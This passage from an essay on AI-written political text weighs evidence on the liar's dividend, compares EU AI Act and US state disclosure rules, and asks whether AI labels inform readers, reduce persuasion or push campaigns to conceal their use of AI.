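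Nobody has repeated a label experiment at intervals to see whether the public's response is changing. The closest case is the COVID-19 study, which followed much the same procedure as earlier work by Boissin and colleagues on conspiracy theories in general. That earlier work found no meaningful difference between AI and human labels. Ballot's team suggest that people may have grown warier of chatbots since then, or may be warier of them about health. Because both the date and the topic changed, we can't tell from the two studies which explanation is right.

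## What the findings imply for disclosure rules

Palmer and Spirling's warning about the liar's dividend is an inference, as is their suggestion that voters may see LLMs as dangerous. Their experiment did not include a politician dismissing anything as fake, but other researchers have tested the liar's dividend directly.

### How the liar's dividend works

The process starts with a true and damaging story, such as a report that a mayor insulted some of the city's voters. The mayor calls the report a fake. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, this sounds less absurd than it once would have. Some voters become unsure whether the insult happened, and supporters who wanted a reason to stay loyal now have one. As a result, the mayor loses less support than he or she otherwise would have.

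Palmer and Spirling's blind comparison addresses only whether language models can write convincing text. Such text is also more dangerous when it serves as evidence than when it makes an argument. An email supposedly leaked from a politician, for example, is evidence about that politician only if they wrote it.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some people watched a video of the remarks while others read a report based on its transcript. The politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed the story was misinformation. One version of this claim played on uncertainty about what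 is true, and the other blamed political opponents to rally supporters.

The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician, compared with silence, in the two experiments that used both formats. The figures are in standard deviations.

| Experiment | False claim | Written report | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Uncertainty | 0.19 | No significant gain |
| February 2021 | Blaming opponents | 0.15 | No significant gain |
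| November 2022 | Uncertainty | 0.24 | No significant gain |
| November 2022 | Blaming opponents | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Politicians kept more support when they falsely called a text report misinformation. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read the report and saw no response from the politician said they would not support that politician. After a false claim of misinformation, 32 to 34 per cent said so. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more supportive.

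Video was much harder to deny than a written story. The one exception came just after the 2022 elections, and Schiff and colleagues can't tell whether stronger party feeling, greater familiarity with deepfakes (realistic recordings and images made or altered by AI) or a different pool of participants explains it. The wording may also explain part of the difference between formats, because politicians called the video a deepfake, which implies that somebody put effort into faking it, but they only had to deny the written story.

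It is less clear that the lies worked by making people doubt the evidence. In most of the experiments, support rose without a detectable fall in belief in the scandal. Belief did fall in the last experiment, from 44 per cent to about 36, when the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words. False claims of misinformation also worked better than apologies, but Schiff and colleagues describe them only as "at least as effective" as a simple denial. If a simple denial does about as well, much of the benefit comes from denial itself, which politicians used long before fake videos existed. The researchers found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain in support.

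These results give some support to Palmer and Spirling's warning, because LLMs produce text and text is what politicians could most easily deny. However, the text in these experiments was an account of something a politician had said aloud. Claiming that a chatbot wrote an email is a different excuse, and it may work better or worse. Labelling rules would be a weak defence against this excuse. A forger can leave the label off, so a missing label doesn't prove that an email is genuine.

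### What EU law requires

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat communicating opinions as informing the public, and politics as a matter of public interest. Their examples of covered text don't include a campaign post, but an argument about immigration on a party's public page seems to fit. A message to a small private group doesn't, because it isn't published.

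Readers must be able to see the disclosure when they first encounter the text, so a notice in the terms of use is not enough.

Under a large exception, the text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's guidelines set a fairly demanding standard for review. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the spelling or quickly approving the text doesn't qualify. Whoever takes editorial responsibility should also make their identity and contact details easy to find. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

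The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers text published from that date on, even if an AI wrote it earlier. A July 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin.

The amendment did allow a short delay for a different duty, which requires companies that provide generative AI to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. Systems already on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). These marks are meant for detection software, so they do little to help someone reading a post on a phone.

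Breaking the transparency rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies.

### What US states require

State laws on AI in political advertising grew largely out of concern about deepfakes, and many don't cover plain text. Michigan's law, as enacted in 2023, requires a disclaimer on paid political advertisements that contain AI-generated images, audio or video. Wisconsin's law, enacted in 2024, covers audio and video.

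New York's 2024 law includes text in its list of media, but it targets realistic depictions of things that did not happen. It might cover a fabricated exchange between an opponent and a donor, but it would not cover an honest argument for lower taxes, even if an LLM wrote every word.

### A campaign worker's post

Suppose a campaign worker in an EU country asks an LLM for five arguments for more immigration, picks one, edits it and posts it on the campaign's public page. The duty to label falls on the campaign, assuming it is a legal entity, because the worker uses the LLM on its behalf. The social media platform doesn't have this duty if it only hosts the post. Someone who posted the same text in a purely personal capacity would not have to label it either.

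Whether the campaign needs a label depends on what the picking and editing involved. The table applies the European Commission's guidelines to four versions of the case.

| What happened before posting | Label required in the EU? |
|---|---|
| The worker picked the most rousing draft and corrected its grammar | Yes |
| A knowledgeable worker checked the facts and substance, and the campaign took editorial responsibility | No |
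| The same, but the LLM then substantially reworked the approved text | Yes |
| A second AI system checked the draft and the worker skimmed it | Yes |

Michigan and Wisconsin would not require an AI disclaimer on any of these versions of the post, because it contains only text. New York's rule would apply only if the post realistically depicted an invented event.

The EU exception makes Palmer and Spirling's labelled comparison harder to apply. They curated their arguments, which alone would not remove the duty to label, because people can select a persuasive draft without checking its facts. But a campaign that selects a draft may well check it too, and can then publish it without a label. Labels will therefore probably appear mostly on text that nobody has properly reviewed. If readers learn this, an AI label might justifiably put them off more than it did in the experiment.

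### Informing readers

The Commission's stated aims include helping people make informed decisions and reducing deception and manipulation at scale. Labels can inform people about authorship, since nearly everyone in Gallegos's experiment believed the label they saw. But survey participants are paid to read what is in front of them, and people scrolling through a feed may never notice a label, so the experiment isn't evidence that labels usually inform readers.

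Labels could be worthwhile even if they leave persuasion unchanged, because readers may want to know that a machine wrote an argument even if they still accept it. Whether they are entitled to that information is a question about values, which an experiment can't settle.

Knowing who wrote a set of posts can also help readers judge how many people share a view. Fifty posts against a new road, apparently by fifty residents, suggest that many people object to it, even if one person produced them all with an LLM. Labels could correct that false impression without making any single post less convincing. The label experiments described above did not test this, but researchers could do so by asking readers how many people they think hold a view. The EU exception also limits the benefit, because that one person could lawfully publish all fifty posts without labels after reviewing them and taking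 editorial responsibility for them.

### Reducing persuasion

There is less evidence that labels reduce the persuasiveness of AI-written arguments. Gallegos's team detected no average reduction in attitude change from labeling, although they could not rule out a modest one.

It is also debatable whether labels should aim to make readers discount what an LLM writes. A label that did this for everything an LLM writes would weaken accurate arguments along with misleading ones, and it would not help readers decide which claims to doubt. The fact-check in the liar's dividend research is a better model for dealing with falsehoods because it addresses whether a claim is true. But fact-checking takes more work than adding a label, and someone has to do it for each claim.

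### Deterring use and encouraging concealment

Labels might instead discourage campaigns from using AI. In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested AI disclaimers on political advertisements and found that they hurt the candidate who ran the advertisement, even when the use of AI was harmless. Similarly, participants in the study by Böhm's team thought less of an AI adviser but not of its advice. A campaign may care more about damage to its candidate than about damage to one argument. But the experiment measured only how the public reacted, so it doesn't show whether disclaimers lead campaigns to use less AI.

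The same damage gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose a label costs a campaign L in lost goodwill, the chance that a regulator catches an unlabelled post is p, and the resulting fine and embarrassment cost F. A campaign that cares only about these costs will do better by hiding the AI whenever

L > p × F.

Suppose a campaign that hides its use of AI has a 1 per cent chance of being caught, and being caught would cost it €50,000. It would then save money, on average, by leaving off the label whenever the label would do more than €500 worth of damage. The chance of being caught may be very low for text, because an edited LLM draft can look much like anything else a campaign office produces.

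It is hard for a label to deter AI use without also encouraging concealment. If a label does a campaign no harm, the campaign has no reason to hide its use of AI or to stop using it. Gallegos's experiment found no detectable penalty from labelling, which is disappointing for people who want labels to reduce persuasion but encouraging for people who want campaigns to comply. In the EU, a campaign that dislikes labels can legally avoid them by reviewing its text properly, and encouraging such review may well be the rule's most useful effect. None of these experiments collected evidence on how often campaigns review AI text, conceal their use of AI or give it up.

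Another objection is that labels on some texts may make the others seem more trustworthy. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported this effect for a different kind of label. When warnings appeared on only some false headlines, people judged the unmarked false headlines to be more accurate. An AI label doesn't say that a text is false, so the effect might be weaker. Gallegos's participants each read a single message, and Palmer and Spirling's judges saw labels on either all the arguments or none, so neither experiment could have detected this effect. The risk seems real under the EU rules, because a campaign that has reviewed an LLM's draft can lawfully publish it without a label, and readers may then mistake it for a person's own work.
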